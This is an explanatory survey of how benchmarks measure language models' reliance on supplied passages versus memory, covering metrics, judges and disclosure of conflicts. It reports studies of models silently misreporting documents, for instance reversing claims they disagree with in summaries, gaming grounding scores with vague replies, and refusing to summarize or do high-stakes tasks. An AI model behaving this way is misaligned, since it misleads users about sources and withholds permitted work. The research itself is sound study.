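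Some of those replies may have mixed the two sources. In the Bobby Moore item, a model that accepts the false US citizenship but recalls the real US president at the time will answer "Joe Biden". This matches neither the passage's answer, Željko Komšić, nor the answer from memory, Charles III.

A ratio near zero can also make a model look more faithful to the passage than it is. Longpre and colleagues tested a system that could answer only by copying words from the passage. Its ratio was negligible because the swap had removed the original answer from the text. But on questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute at least 15 percent of the time, and 27 percent on news questions. In a sample of 40 such answers, 26 were unrelated stretches of the passage.

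### What the ratio showed in 2021 and 2022

Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models of four sizes on real search queries. On questions that appeared in the training data, or whose answers did, the memorization ratio rose from under 15 percent for the 60-million-parameter model to at least 50 percent for the 11-billion-parameter model. The researchers saw no sign of the rise leveling off.

Larger models might have higher memorization ratios because they more often give a memorized answer when they have one, or only because they have memorized more answers. Suppose two models both give the memorized answer in 60 percent of conflicts where they have one, and follow the passage whenever they don't. If the small model has memorized the answers to 200 of 1,000 questions and the large one 800, their ratios will be 12 and 48 percent. The 2021 experiment could not separate these explanations because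 it had no closed-book question.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) did include that check. Across its 31 models, the rank correlation between size and the share of remembered answers was 0.53, so larger models did tend to give remembered answers more often. But recall without a conflict also rose with size. In Pythia, a family of open research models, it rose from 13 percent in the smallest model to 53 percent in the largest. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so on those questions they had no remembered answer for the context to override.

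The share of remembered answers also depended on factors other than model size. Training after the initial stage raised it by 21 percentage points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 13 in Qwen3. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question while keeping the false statement the same changed the share by 95 points, so a single ratio describes how a model behaves with a particular prompt.

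Longpre and colleagues also found that the quality of the training documents affected the ratio. They trained some models on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often. These models gave the remembered answer more often when given an altered passage. Training on passages that always contained the answer reduced the ratio. This adjustment seems reasonable, since a model trained mostly on unhelpful documents has less reason to rely on a new one. A high ratio in such a model may reflect its training conditions more than a general resistance to evidence.

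*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) extended the experiment to systems that read up to 100 passages. The main system was Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based model that combines information from all the passages as it writes its answer. The researchers replaced the answer in every passage. The results below are for real search queries.

| Passages per question in training | Passages in the test | Memory | Passage | Neither | Memorization ratio |
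|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 3.0% | 69.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.7% | 53.1% | 44.2% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% | 27.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% | 3.6% |

The ratio was low for models trained on several passages, even when they were tested with only one. Training thus seems to have mattered more than the number of passages at test time. The search results contained the right answer 89 percent of the time with 100 passages, compared with 49 percent with one, so relying on the passages was reasonable for these models. The rows are not strictly comparable, because each includes only the questions that its model had first answered correctly. Even so, the result corrected the impression from 2021 that systems of this kind mostly ignore their documents.

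When the researchers changed the answer in only half of the relevant passages, the system trained on 100 passages gave the original answer 52 percent of the time and the substitute 25 percent, a memorization ratio of 68 percent. The same system's ratio was 3.6 percent when every passage was altered. The researchers concluded that the system uses memory to break ties between passages. That is plausible, though the original answer may also have fitted the surrounding text better. Because half of the passages still contained the original answer, giving that answer no longer shows that the model answered from memory.

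### Training on substitutions

Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to their training data, equal in number to a quarter of the original set. Training on them lowered the memorization ratio and raised accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

| Questions | Memorization ratio | Accuracy on unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| From the training data | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New, with answers that occurred in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
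| New, with answers that did not occur in training | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| News questions | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on unfamiliar questions but fell by 6 on the training questions, presumably because the model had been answering some of those correctly from memory.

Accuracy improved most on the questions where the memorization ratio was already only 1.5 percent. A model that ignores the passage on such a question will probably give an answer it remembers from another question. That answer matches neither source, so the ratio could barely reflect the error that the training corrected.

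### Scores that count every reply

Context-faithfulness scores put all the replies in the denominator. For ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues compute:

- P_c = replies that match the passage's answer / all replies
- P_o = replies that match the original answer / all replies
- M_R = P_o / (P_o + P_c)
- EM = replies that consist of exactly the passage's answer / all replies

Huang and colleagues call the two shares "context recall" and "memory recall". In the invented example, P_c is 10 percent for model A and 50 percent for model B, so it distinguishes two models with the same ratio. But P_c is also 50 percent for model C, which never gave a remembered answer, so P_c alone doesn't show whether the other replies were remembered answers or something else.

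This limits what readers can learn from FaithEval. FaithEval scores a reply as correct if the reply mentions the expected answer, and it doesn't report a separate share of answers from memory. The score therefore doesn't show what GPT-4o answered when it didn't give the answer in a false science passage. It may have given the true scientific answer, picked another wrong option or declined to choose. Readers can reasonably suspect that most of these replies came from memory, since GPT-4o knew nearly all the answers, but the score can't confirm this.

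ConFiQA's matching rules also treat the two sources differently. A reply counts towards P_c only if it contains neither the original answer nor a negation of the passage's answer, while P_o has no such exclusion. Suppose a model replies that the passage makes *Gully Boy* an American film, which would imply the dollar, but that the film is actually Indian and India's currency is the rupee. This reply can count for memory but not for the passage. Models that explain a disagreement will therefore tend to get a higher memorization ratio than models that give one answer without mentioning the disagreement.

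### Matching replies to answers

Exact matching rejects many correct replies. In one of Longpre and colleagues' items, the original answer was "the Houston Astros" and the model replied "the astros", which was counted as neither the original nor the substitute. In another, the substitute was "New Amsterdam" and the model replied "Amsterdam". Of 40 sampled "neither" answers to ordinary swaps, three were forms of the original answer and five were forms of the substitute, so a fifth of the sample was in that category only because of the matching rule.

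The problem is much worse with conversational models, which answer in sentences. On ConFiQA's simplest set, Llama-2-7B gave the passage's answer in 61.5 percent of its replies (P_c), but its exact-match score was 0.5 percent. A prompt that presented the passage as somebody's opinion and added instructions raised the exact-match score to 54.7 percent but P_c only to 77.3 percent, so most of the apparent gain in exact match came from the form of the replies.

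Searching for the answer anywhere in the reply avoids this but creates false matches. For example, "Ridley Scott did not direct it" contains the name Ridley Scott. A rule that excludes negations would reject that reply, but a crude one would also reject "Ridley Scott, not Christopher Nolan", which follows the passage. Short answers can also match inside longer words, as "India" does in "Indiana", unless the program requires whole words.

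FaithEval's looser rule for unanswerable questions, which accepts any reply containing "not", has a similar weakness. One question is whether carpooling or transit had more commuters in Dallas in 2009, and the passage doesn't contain the answer. The reply "carpooling, not transit" would count as a refusal to answer. The looser rule raised Mistral-7B's score from 29.0 to 39.5 percent, but knowing how many of the newly accepted replies were real refusals would require reading them.

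A tester with access to token probabilities can compare the probabilities of the two candidate answers instead of scoring the reply. *Memory vs. Context?* used this method to check its text matching, which looked only at the first ten tokens and could miss an answer that came after a preamble. The two methods agreed closely. However, the probability method assigns every item to one of the two candidates, so it loses the "neither" category even if the model would have said something else.

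### Model judges

A language model acting as judge can recognize aliases and negations that text matching misses. In a conflict test, though, the reference answer may contradict the judge's knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026) measured how this affects grading, using 13 judges and four sets of questions. Each question had a true and a false reference, and a candidate answer matching each. Every judge graded all four combinations of reference and candidate. When the false reference was a random answer of the same type, accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, was as follows:

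| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the candidates matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50 percent. Accuracy fell most when the reference and the candidate were both false, a case where the judge should have accepted the answer. One judge marked "Lando Norris" as incorrect even though that was the reference answer. In a faithfulness test, such errors deny credit to models that followed the passage, so the test understates how often they follow it.

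To find the cause, the researchers took questions a judge had answered incorrectly and used its wrong answer as the reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could evidently follow the marking procedure when the reference agreed with their knowledge.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. For GPT-4o on the science questions, a firmer instruction to use the reference reduced the gap between true and random false references from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step widened that gap to 66.2 points but narrowed the gap between true and plausible false references.

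GPT-5's small losses suggest that newer judges have much less of this problem. But *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a small bias can be larger than the effect being measured. Nine open-weight models turned structured facts, both true and altered, into sentences, and judges rated each text's faithfulness from 1 to 5. Altered facts lowered the average rating by 0.049 when Kimi K3 was the judge, and by 0.177 when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same texts.

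DeepSeek agreed less well with human ratings, and even less on a fresh sample, so the researchers preferred Kimi's result. But Kimi was also biased, rating texts 0.35 points higher than people did when the facts were true and 0.16 points higher when they were altered. This difference of 0.19 points is nearly four times the effect Kimi had measured, so the judge's bias alone could have produced that effect. Some conflicts were real. For example, when given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620. But the experiment offers little evidence that such cases were common.

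### Correcting a judge's errors

A tester can estimate a judge's error rates by having people mark a sample of the same replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction long used for medical tests:

true share = (judged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the proportion of correct replies that the judge accepts, and specificity is the proportion of incorrect replies that it rejects. Suppose a model follows the passage in 80 percent of its replies, and the judge accepts 60 percent of those replies and 5 percent of the rest. The measured score is then 49 percent. Putting the score of 0.49, the sensitivity of 0.60 and the specificity of 0.95 into the formula gives 0.44 / 0.55, which recovers the 80 percent.

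The human-marked sample has to include conflict items, because a judge's error rates on ordinary questions can be very different. The correction also fails when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is close to zero. The judge's marks then carry almost no information about whether an answer matched the reference, and no formula can recover that information. GPT-4o's 49.8 percent on the science questions is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so the two add up to 0.996 and the denominator is −0.004.

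Error rates may also differ between the models under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined two models' answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the denominator was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. A comparison using shared error rates for both models confidently favored the wrong one. A tester who wants to rank models should therefore have people mark some replies from each.

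### What to report

The basic result should be the percentages of all replies that match memory, the passage and neither. Readers can calculate the memorization ratio from these percentages but can't recover them from the ratio. It also helps to read a sample of the "neither" replies and sort them by type, since a developer would handle an invented answer quite differently from a refusal.

Testers should also split the three shares by whether the model had a closed-book answer and, if so, how firmly it held it. This split would show that the two models in the example, which knew 200 and 800 facts, behaved identically on the facts they knew. Repeating the test with a few wordings of the question would show whether the result depends on one prompt.

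Every share also needs an interval. If models A and B each answered 1,000 questions, A's ratio of 0.5 is based on only 200 replies and has a 95 percent interval of about 0.43 to 0.57, while B's is based on all 1,000 and has an interval of about 0.47 to 0.53. When a test includes several replies to the same question, the tester should compute the interval by resampling whole questions, as Kochelka and colleagues did with their source facts, because replies to one question tend to succeed or fail together. If a judge marked the replies, the interval must also include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge has 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity and accepts 30 percent of replies, getting an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human-marked examples, even with an unlimited number of test questions.

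## Measuring what the chosen answer leaves out

Suppose a model gives Christopher Nolan a 99 percent probability of having directed *The Dark Knight*, reads a passage naming Ridley Scott, and then gives Nolan 55 percent. It still answers "Nolan", so the memorization ratio records no effect. A second model drops from 51 to 49 percent and counts as having switched. The ratio is also the same whether a model repeats "Scott" without comment or answers "Scott" but warns the user that the passage looks wrong. Testers can detect the change in probability from token probabilities and the warning by grading the full reply.

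### How far a passage moves the probabilities

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a persuasion score for passages. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the model's answers with and without the passage:

persuasion score = sum over all answers of P(answer | passage, question) × ln [P(answer | passage, question) / P(answer | question)]

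The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A score of 0 means that the passage changed nothing. If there are only two possible answers and the passage moves the model from 90 percent Nolan and 10 percent Scott to 20 percent Nolan and 80 percent Scott, the score is:

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) = −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36 nats

Other movements show what the score responds to.

| Probability of Nolan, before → after | Does the answer change? | Persuasion score |
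|---|---|---|
| 90% → 20% | Yes | 1.36 |
| 99% → 55% | No | 1.39 |
| 51% → 49% | Yes | less than 0.001 |
| 60% → 95% | No | 0.33 |

The model keeps its answer in the second movement, but that movement scores slightly higher than the first because Scott's probability rises 45-fold from a very low start. In the last row, a passage naming Scott makes the model more confident in Nolan, and this also counts as persuasion in the score.

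The formula doesn't account for truth or the strength of the evidence. A move from 90 to 20 percent scores 1.36 nats whether the passage is the film's official credits or an anonymous rumor, and whether or not Scott directed the film. The score therefore can't show whether the model should have moved, or how far.

The companion metric, the susceptibility score, is the average persuasion score over many passages, weighted by each passage's probability. It measures how easily context changes a model's answer to a given question about a specific person, place or thing. Du and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Harry hugged Voldemort" and a question about how friendly the two are. A model trained on the Harry Potter books has reason to discount the hug, but if the sentence is about Susie and Alia, the model has little other information to use.

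Anyone comparing published susceptibility scores should check which answer distribution the researchers used as the one "without the passage". The formal definition uses the average of the model's answer distributions over all the passages. Susceptibility then equals the mutual information between passage and answer, which is how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about the answer. A tester might instead use the closed-book distribution, which gives different scores. Suppose one passage lowers the model's probability of answering "Nolan" from 90 to 20 percent, and an equally probable passage leaves it at 90 percent. The average score is 0.68 nats measured from the closed-book distribution, but 0.28 nats from the average of the two distributions with a passage.

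### What the scores track

Du and colleagues tested the scores on six Pythia models, using 122 topics from YAGO, a public database of facts. For each topic, such as capitals or official languages, they took 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 invented, and wrote 600 short contexts. A third of the contexts stated an answer plainly, a third added a word such as "definitely", and a third denied the answer.

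To check that the persuasion score measures persuasion, they compared contexts whose answer the 6.9-billion-parameter model adopted with contexts that left its original answer in place. The adopted contexts had significantly higher scores on 59 percent of topics for open questions but only 34 percent for yes/no questions, which is modest support for the score. Some of the other topics may have had too little data to show a difference, but the score also counts shifts unrelated to accepting the context's answer.

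Other checks went better. On 83 to 100 percent of topics, depending on the model and question type, contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were more persuasive than contexts about something else. Rewording hardly changed the scores for yes/no questions but changed them more for open questions, partly because "The capital of Slovenia is" can continue in more ways than "What is the capital of Slovenia?" can be answered.

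The researchers also calculated a memorization ratio for each entity, which measures how often the model keeps its original answer when the question stays the same and the context varies. The highest susceptibility scores fell as this ratio rose. A model that nearly always keeps its answer has usually changed its probabilities little, but if it often switches, the probability of its original answer may have dropped a lot or only from 51 to 49 percent. On yes/no questions, however, typical susceptibility mostly rose with the ratio. The original answer to all of these questions was "yes", and the researchers suspect that some contexts made the model more confident in it.

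Familiar entities had lower susceptibility scores. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities scored significantly lower than invented ones on 73 of the 122 topics for open questions and on 61 for yes/no questions. The gap generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model. Scores also tended to be lower for entities that appeared with their answers more often in the training data, but the rank correlation was weak (−0.23).

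This is roughly how a model should behave, since it has no basis for disputing a claim about an unfamiliar person. Familiarity is an incomplete guide, however. Augenstein reports that in the DynamicQA experiments, which used a version of the persuasion score adapted to compare meanings, a fact's frequency of change predicted persuasion better than its popularity did. Low susceptibility is a fault for facts that change often.

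### Adding a direction

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) corrects one weakness of the original score, which measures how far the model moved but not towards what answer. Its targeted persuasion score measures how much closer the passage brings the model to a chosen target. In its simplest form, the score is the target's probability with the passage minus its probability without the passage. The move from 10 to 80 percent Scott scores +0.7 if the target is Scott and −0.7 if the target is Nolan.

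A more elaborate version accounts for how similar the answers are, so that on a ten-point scale, 7 counts as closer to 9 than 3 does. The researchers used it on sets of ten film reviews, nine positive and one negative. The negative review lowered the score more when it came first or last than when it came in the middle. The ratings the models actually gave did not show this pattern.

Hagström and colleagues objected that a change in the whole answer distribution may be unrelated to what the passage says. Their measure, used on the fact-checking evidence in DRUID, uses only the probabilities of "True", "False" and "None", and is positive when these shift in the direction the evidence supports. It also divides each change by the largest change possible in that direction. For example, a rise from 10 to 80 percent is 70 points out of a possible 90, or 78 percent.

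Adding a direction makes these scores easier to interpret, but the tester still has to decide whether movement towards the target is good. Testers also can't get the probabilities these scores need from many commercial models. Du and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both approximated the answer distribution with next-token probabilities, which can't separate "New York" from "New Delhi" if both begin with the token "New". The method also works poorly for long replies, which have no short list of possible answers.

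### Whether the model discloses the conflict

Probabilities don't show what the user learns. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo and colleagues examined whether models tell the user that a document contradicts what the models know. Their main dataset has 86 questions to which all five models in the study knew the answers. The questions cover health, psychology and economics and come from MMLU-Pro, a set of advanced multiple-choice questions.

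For each question, a language model wrote a passage supporting a plausible wrong answer. The passage was then rewritten in three registers: a casual LinkedIn post, an encyclopedia-style article with references, and a formal paper for professionals. The researchers paired each document with a low-stakes and a high-stakes task. In the high-stakes task, a defined audience would rely on the result because it came from an authoritative source.

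One question describes a young man with a stab wound to the chest, whose symptoms call for draining the sac around the heart. The false documents recommend draining the chest cavity instead. In the casual version, a fictional trauma surgeon gives this advice in a post with 428 reactions. The low-stakes user wants help expanding personal study notes, and the high-stakes user wants to update an emergency department's resuscitation protocol.

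Before running these tasks, the researchers gave the models a simpler multiple-choice test using only the encyclopedia-style documents and items from ConflictQA and FaithEval. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether the short justification given with each answer mentioned a conflict between the document's central claim and the tested model's knowledge.

Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. Models followed the document in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose claims are often easy to recognize as false. The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often.

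The most common failure was *silent adoption*, in which the model follows the false document and doesn't mention a conflict. In *flagged adoption*, most visible in Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, the model mentions the conflict but still chooses the document's answer. Both get the same score if only the answer is graded, but the difference matters a lot to a doctor revising a protocol, because a warning gives the doctor a reason to check.

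Every model was more likely to keep its own answer when it flagged the conflict. An implausible document could cause a model both to flag the conflict and to keep its answer, so this doesn't establish that flagging helps a model keep its answer. Training a model to add warnings might therefore not improve its answers.

A model that silently adopts an answer may still have noticed the conflict, although Luo and colleagues describe silent adoption as a failure to register it. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning, the working text they produce before replying, than in their justification. Chat products often hide this reasoning, so the user doesn't see those mentions. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged conflicts far more often in its justification than in its reasoning. A benchmark should therefore score reasoning and justification separately,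 and use the reply to judge what the user was told.

When a model's reasoning is unavailable, a tester can ask it about the conflict directly. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested this with pairs of incompatible instructions. When asked whether they could satisfy both, models acknowledged the conflict in 72 percent of responses. While doing the task, they acknowledged it in 22 percent, mentioned some tension in another 36 percent, and said nothing about it in 42 percent. The same check would suit factual conflicts, but the question is itself a hint, so a model that spots the problem when asked may not have noticed it during the task.

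### Disclosure in realistic tasks

In the realistic tasks, Luo and colleagues also marked whether the model did the work and whether it corrected the false claim. They noted whether the reply separated the document's claims from the model's own knowledge, whether it helped the reader check the claim, and whether a refusal came with an alternative.

GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more high-stakes tasks than the others, but was less likely to flag the conflict when it did comply. These two were the only models that complied less at high stakes. Warnings were about equally common at both levels of stakes. The more formal the document was, the less clear replies were about which claims came from it.

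Only nine of the 74 refusals the researchers read were complete, with no output. About 60 percent of the 74 cited clinical accuracy. Some offered to draft a corrected version, and others supplied one. A test that records only whether a model completed the task would miss this help.

The five models rated the plausibility of each encyclopedia-style document from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already true), and the researchers averaged the ratings. The rate of warnings fell from nearly 100 percent for the least plausible documents to about 25 percent for the most plausible. This is worrying because subtle errors are the ones users are least likely to catch alone. But if five models rate a supposedly false document "already true", the document or its label may be at fault. Subject experts would have to read those documents to find out.

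The study also included true documents written for the correct answers. Models flagged some conflicts in these, but far fewer. A disclosure benchmark needs this comparison because a model that adds a warning to every document would otherwise look perfectly transparent.

Models can also hide a conflict by relying on their memory without saying so. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize paired documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with the model's beliefs. A summary could include a separate disclaimer and still count as faithful. All the aligned models were 4 to 32 percentage points less faithful when they disagreed with the claim. When safety-related documents made claims it disagreed with, one version of the open model Tulu-3 70B silently reversed the claim 47 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this about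 1 percent of the time but refused to summarize 47 percent of the time. Refusals and silent reversals both count as unfaithful, but only the reversals mislead the reader about what the document says.

### ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether a reply reflects disagreement among the documents it is based on. A language model splits the reply into small factual claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Two scores summarize the labels, and lower is better for both:

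- CS-C = claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts / all claims
- CS-R = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Suppose a reply based on four documents makes two claims, "everyone should be vaccinated" and "vaccines prevent disease". Two documents support the first claim and two contradict it by listing medical exceptions. All four support the second. One of the two claims is in conflict, so CS-C is 0.5. The claims have ratios of 0.5 and 0, so CS-R is 0.25. If the first claim instead says that most people should be vaccinated but some have medical reasons not to, all four documents support at least part of it, and both scores fall to 0.

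On ConflictBench, a collection of 2,293 claims with documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash was 93 percent accurate at labeling whether a claim was in conflict. Of 50 errors the researchers read, 28 came from mistakes in the dataset's own labels.

That accuracy doesn't show that a low score means a balanced reply. Liu and colleagues had three models write reports from contradictory documents. Detailed instructions to attribute claims and note conflicts barely changed GPT-5.4-mini's CS-C (0.513 to 0.502) and raised Qwen3-32B's from 0.539 to 0.558. The researchers suggest that the method may split a careful sentence such as "A reports X, but B reports Y" into two one-sided claims and penalize both. Under Luo and colleagues' marking scheme, the same sentence would earn credit for making its sources clear.

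The formulas have other gaps. A claim that every document contradicts adds nothing to CS-C, because no document supports it, even though its CS-R ratio is 1. Both scores also give every document equal weight, so a conspiracy website can make a well-established claim count as conflicting. In one experiment, the researchers showed models the detected conflicts and asked them to answer again. This corrected many more wrong answers than it introduced, but one model abandoned its correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore, where only importing and selling it are illegal, because several documents said that chewing it was illegal.

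ConflictScore is most useful for prompts with several documents. It can't detect a conflict with the model's memory, since memory is not one of the documents. If the only passage says Ridley Scott directed *The Dark Knight*, a model that repeats this gets a perfect 0 on both scores.

### Whether the warning reaches the reader

A benchmark can combine disclosure with correctness by counting wrong answers that come without a warning. *Don't Pick a Winner* does this for a method that reports the document's claim, the model's own knowledge and whether they conflict. Of the remaining wrong answers, 49.7 percent came with a conflict warning for a Qwen model, compared with 38.3 percent for a Llama model. When Qwen flagged a conflict with a wrong document, its report of its own knowledge included the correct answer 63.6 percent of the time. In the other cases, the reader would be warned of a conflict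 without being given the correct answer.

These counts assume that readers notice and understand the warning, but *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) suggests that some may not. The paper tested seven models on requests that contained a false statement and asked for study materials or academic papers. The models pushed back in 65 percent of replies, but 29 percent of all replies mixed pushback with praise or agreement, often with the agreement first. In a study with 300 people, participants could still read replies that pushed back as neutral or even as agreeing with the false statement. A judge that searches a reply for any mention of a conflict would give such replies full credit.

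## Why scores that reward one direction mislead

A one-directional score improves whenever a model moves towards one fixed source. The memorization ratio is such a score if lower always counts as better, and so is the share of false claims that a model resists. The argument against treating either as a measure of appropriate reliance has four steps:

1. On each test item, one source supplies the answer that counts as right.
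2. It is the same source on every item.
3. A model can therefore get full marks by always using that source, without weighing any evidence.
4. So a high score doesn't show that a model relies on its sources appropriately, and a rising score doesn't show that it is getting better at this.

The first two claims hold only for some datasets, such as FaithEval's counterfactual items, ConFiQA, and any test in which every passage is false. They don't hold for FaithEval's "unknown" and "conflict" items, because a model that always copies from the passage fails those.

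### Three policies on the same questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions on which memory and the passage disagree and exactly one of them is right. One policy always copies the passage, and another always ignores it. A third uses cues in the passage to weigh the support for each answer, and picks the right source 80 percent of the time, whether that is memory or the passage. In the mixed set in the last column, memory is right on 50 questions and the passage is right on the other 50.

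| Policy | All passages false, passage's answer counts as right | All passages false, true answer counts as right | Mixed set, true answer counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copy | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always ignore | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Weigh the support | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The policy that weighs the support scores lower than a blind policy on both one-sided tests. It scores only 20 percent under the passage standard because it rejects most of the false passages. Using only true passages, as CoFaithfulQA does, doesn't fix this, since copying the passage would still score 100 percent and weighing the support would score 80.

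If a model always gives one of the two answers, its score on the mixed set is:

mixed score = ½ + ½ × (follow rate for true passages − follow rate for false passages)

A blind policy follows both kinds of passage at the same rate, so it scores 50 percent, as does tossing a coin. A one-sided test measures only one of these rates, so it can't show the difference between them. The equal split also matters because with 80 false passages and 20 true ones, ignoring every passage would score 80 percent, the same as weighing the support.

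Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, warned that a model could excel at rejecting wrong documents simply by ignoring every document. Testing with only accurate documents can also mislead, because two models of that time would have scored about the same. When only the document was right, Claude Opus gave the document's answer 90.1 percent of the time and GPT-4o 90.3 percent. But when only the model's own answer was right, Claude Opus kept it 58.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 32.7 percent.

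### Small moves towards a blind policy

A one-directional score rewards every step in its direction, so it can mislead long before a model reaches the extreme of copying everything or ignoring everything. Nobody is likely to release a model at either extreme.

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models about news events from before their training cutoffs and gave them passages with a planted false answer. One prompt let the model use both sources and settle conflicts by its own judgment. Another told it to check the passage's reliability, then answer from the passage or abstain. Under the second prompt, o4-mini's rate of giving the planted answer rose from 33.9 to 87.0 percent. Some of that rise came from the model following instructions, since the prompt ruled out answering from memory. But with true passages o4-mini's accuracy also fell, from 85.8 to 64.2 percent, mostly because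 it abstained. The second prompt therefore made its answers less accurate with both kinds of passage, yet a score that counts the planted answer as correct would rise by 53 points.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained models to prefer answers that reuse the passage's own wording. With only 365 training samples, their version of Llama-3-8B reached 92.8 percent on FaithEval's counterfactual items, compared with 80.2 percent for the best earlier method they tested. It also did well with unaltered passages, but copying is scored as correct there too, so neither comparison includes a case where copying lowers the score. One intended use is medical advice on rare diseases, where a reader may be unable to tell when the copied passage is wrong.

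Training can also push a model the other way. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* that training on misleading items alone teaches a model blanket distrust.

### Why one-directional tests are common

One reason tests reward a single direction is that they are cheaper to build. Entity substitution generates labels at no extra cost, and Longpre and colleagues named the ability to scale cheaply as the main advantage of their automated method. A test where the model should sometimes follow the passage because it is correct needs accurate passages on questions the model gets wrong, and the usual filters remove those questions.

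Scores that reward following the passage also mislead because they assume that search returns reliable text. Sun and colleagues observe in *Task Matters* that most studies assume a model should rely on the passage it is given. This is reasonable for a system that reads Wikipedia, but much less so for one that reads whatever a web search returns.

A single number also makes it easy to rank methods. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) still uses the memorization ratio for this, alongside accuracy. A ranking based only on conflict items would not show accuracy lost on ordinary passages. In *FaithfulRAG*'s tests on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, four of five earlier methods for making Llama-3.1-8B follow its passage lowered accuracy when there was no conflict, one of them by 13.8 points.

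Averaging two one-sided tests doesn't necessarily help. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe a Google ranking that tests answers from documents and answers from memory separately, then averages them with two other scores. They publish the separate results and recommend reading them. But neither test makes a model choose between the two sources, so a model could do well on both by copying every document it gets and using its memory when it gets none.

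### When the passage should win

Following a false passage is correct when the task is to report what the passage says. In the document test on the FACTS leaderboard, each prompt tells the model to use only the supplied text. One prompt supplies an analysis of how federal courts treat medical marijuana cases and asks what the First Circuit concluded. A model that answers from memory fails, even if it remembers the ruling correctly, because the user wants to know what the document says. Software that turns database records into sentences should also reproduce any errors in the records, because users need to see the errors to correct them.

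A false passage also helps a tester find out which source a model used, since an answer that matches both sources can't show this. A tester can use one without believing that models should generally accept falsehoods.

A one-sided test can detect one fault. For example, a hospital that wants summaries of discharge letters can reasonably reject a model that changes the doses in them. But passing the test shows only that the model doesn't have that fault.

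This defense of context faithfulness holds when the prompt says which source to use, the product will work the same way, and whoever reports the score claims only that the model follows documents. It fails for a search chatbot whose users ask about the world. A high faithfulness score doesn't show that such a chatbot handles unreliable web pages well.

Even a legitimate one-sided test needs a check for replies that score well but are useless. Cheng and colleagues note that a model can "hack" a grounding score, which measures whether a document supports the reply, by giving short, vague answers. For example, a model asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy described in a report might reply that it is clean but has some challenges. The report supports this reply, but the reply is too vague to be useful. The FACTS judges therefore also fail any reply that doesn't properly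 address the request.

### Less sycophantic, or less willing to update?

Many tests of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, measure only how often a model gives up a right answer when the user pushes back. A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on such a test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) focuses on changes from right to wrong, although it also defines changes from wrong to right.

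In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested whether models that resist users also resist good evidence. They took MMLU-Pro questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and varied who endorsed it. To make the wrong option tempting, they used the one that a separate Llama model ranked most plausible. The main tests covered GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

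The models adopted wrong answers from many sources besides the user. A professor, a textbook or several agreeing sources swayed them far more often than the user did, and the user swayed them more than an unnamed friend. Results from a lookup tool were especially influential. For most models, the user's claim that the tool had returned an answer was nearly as influential as an actual tool result. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source.

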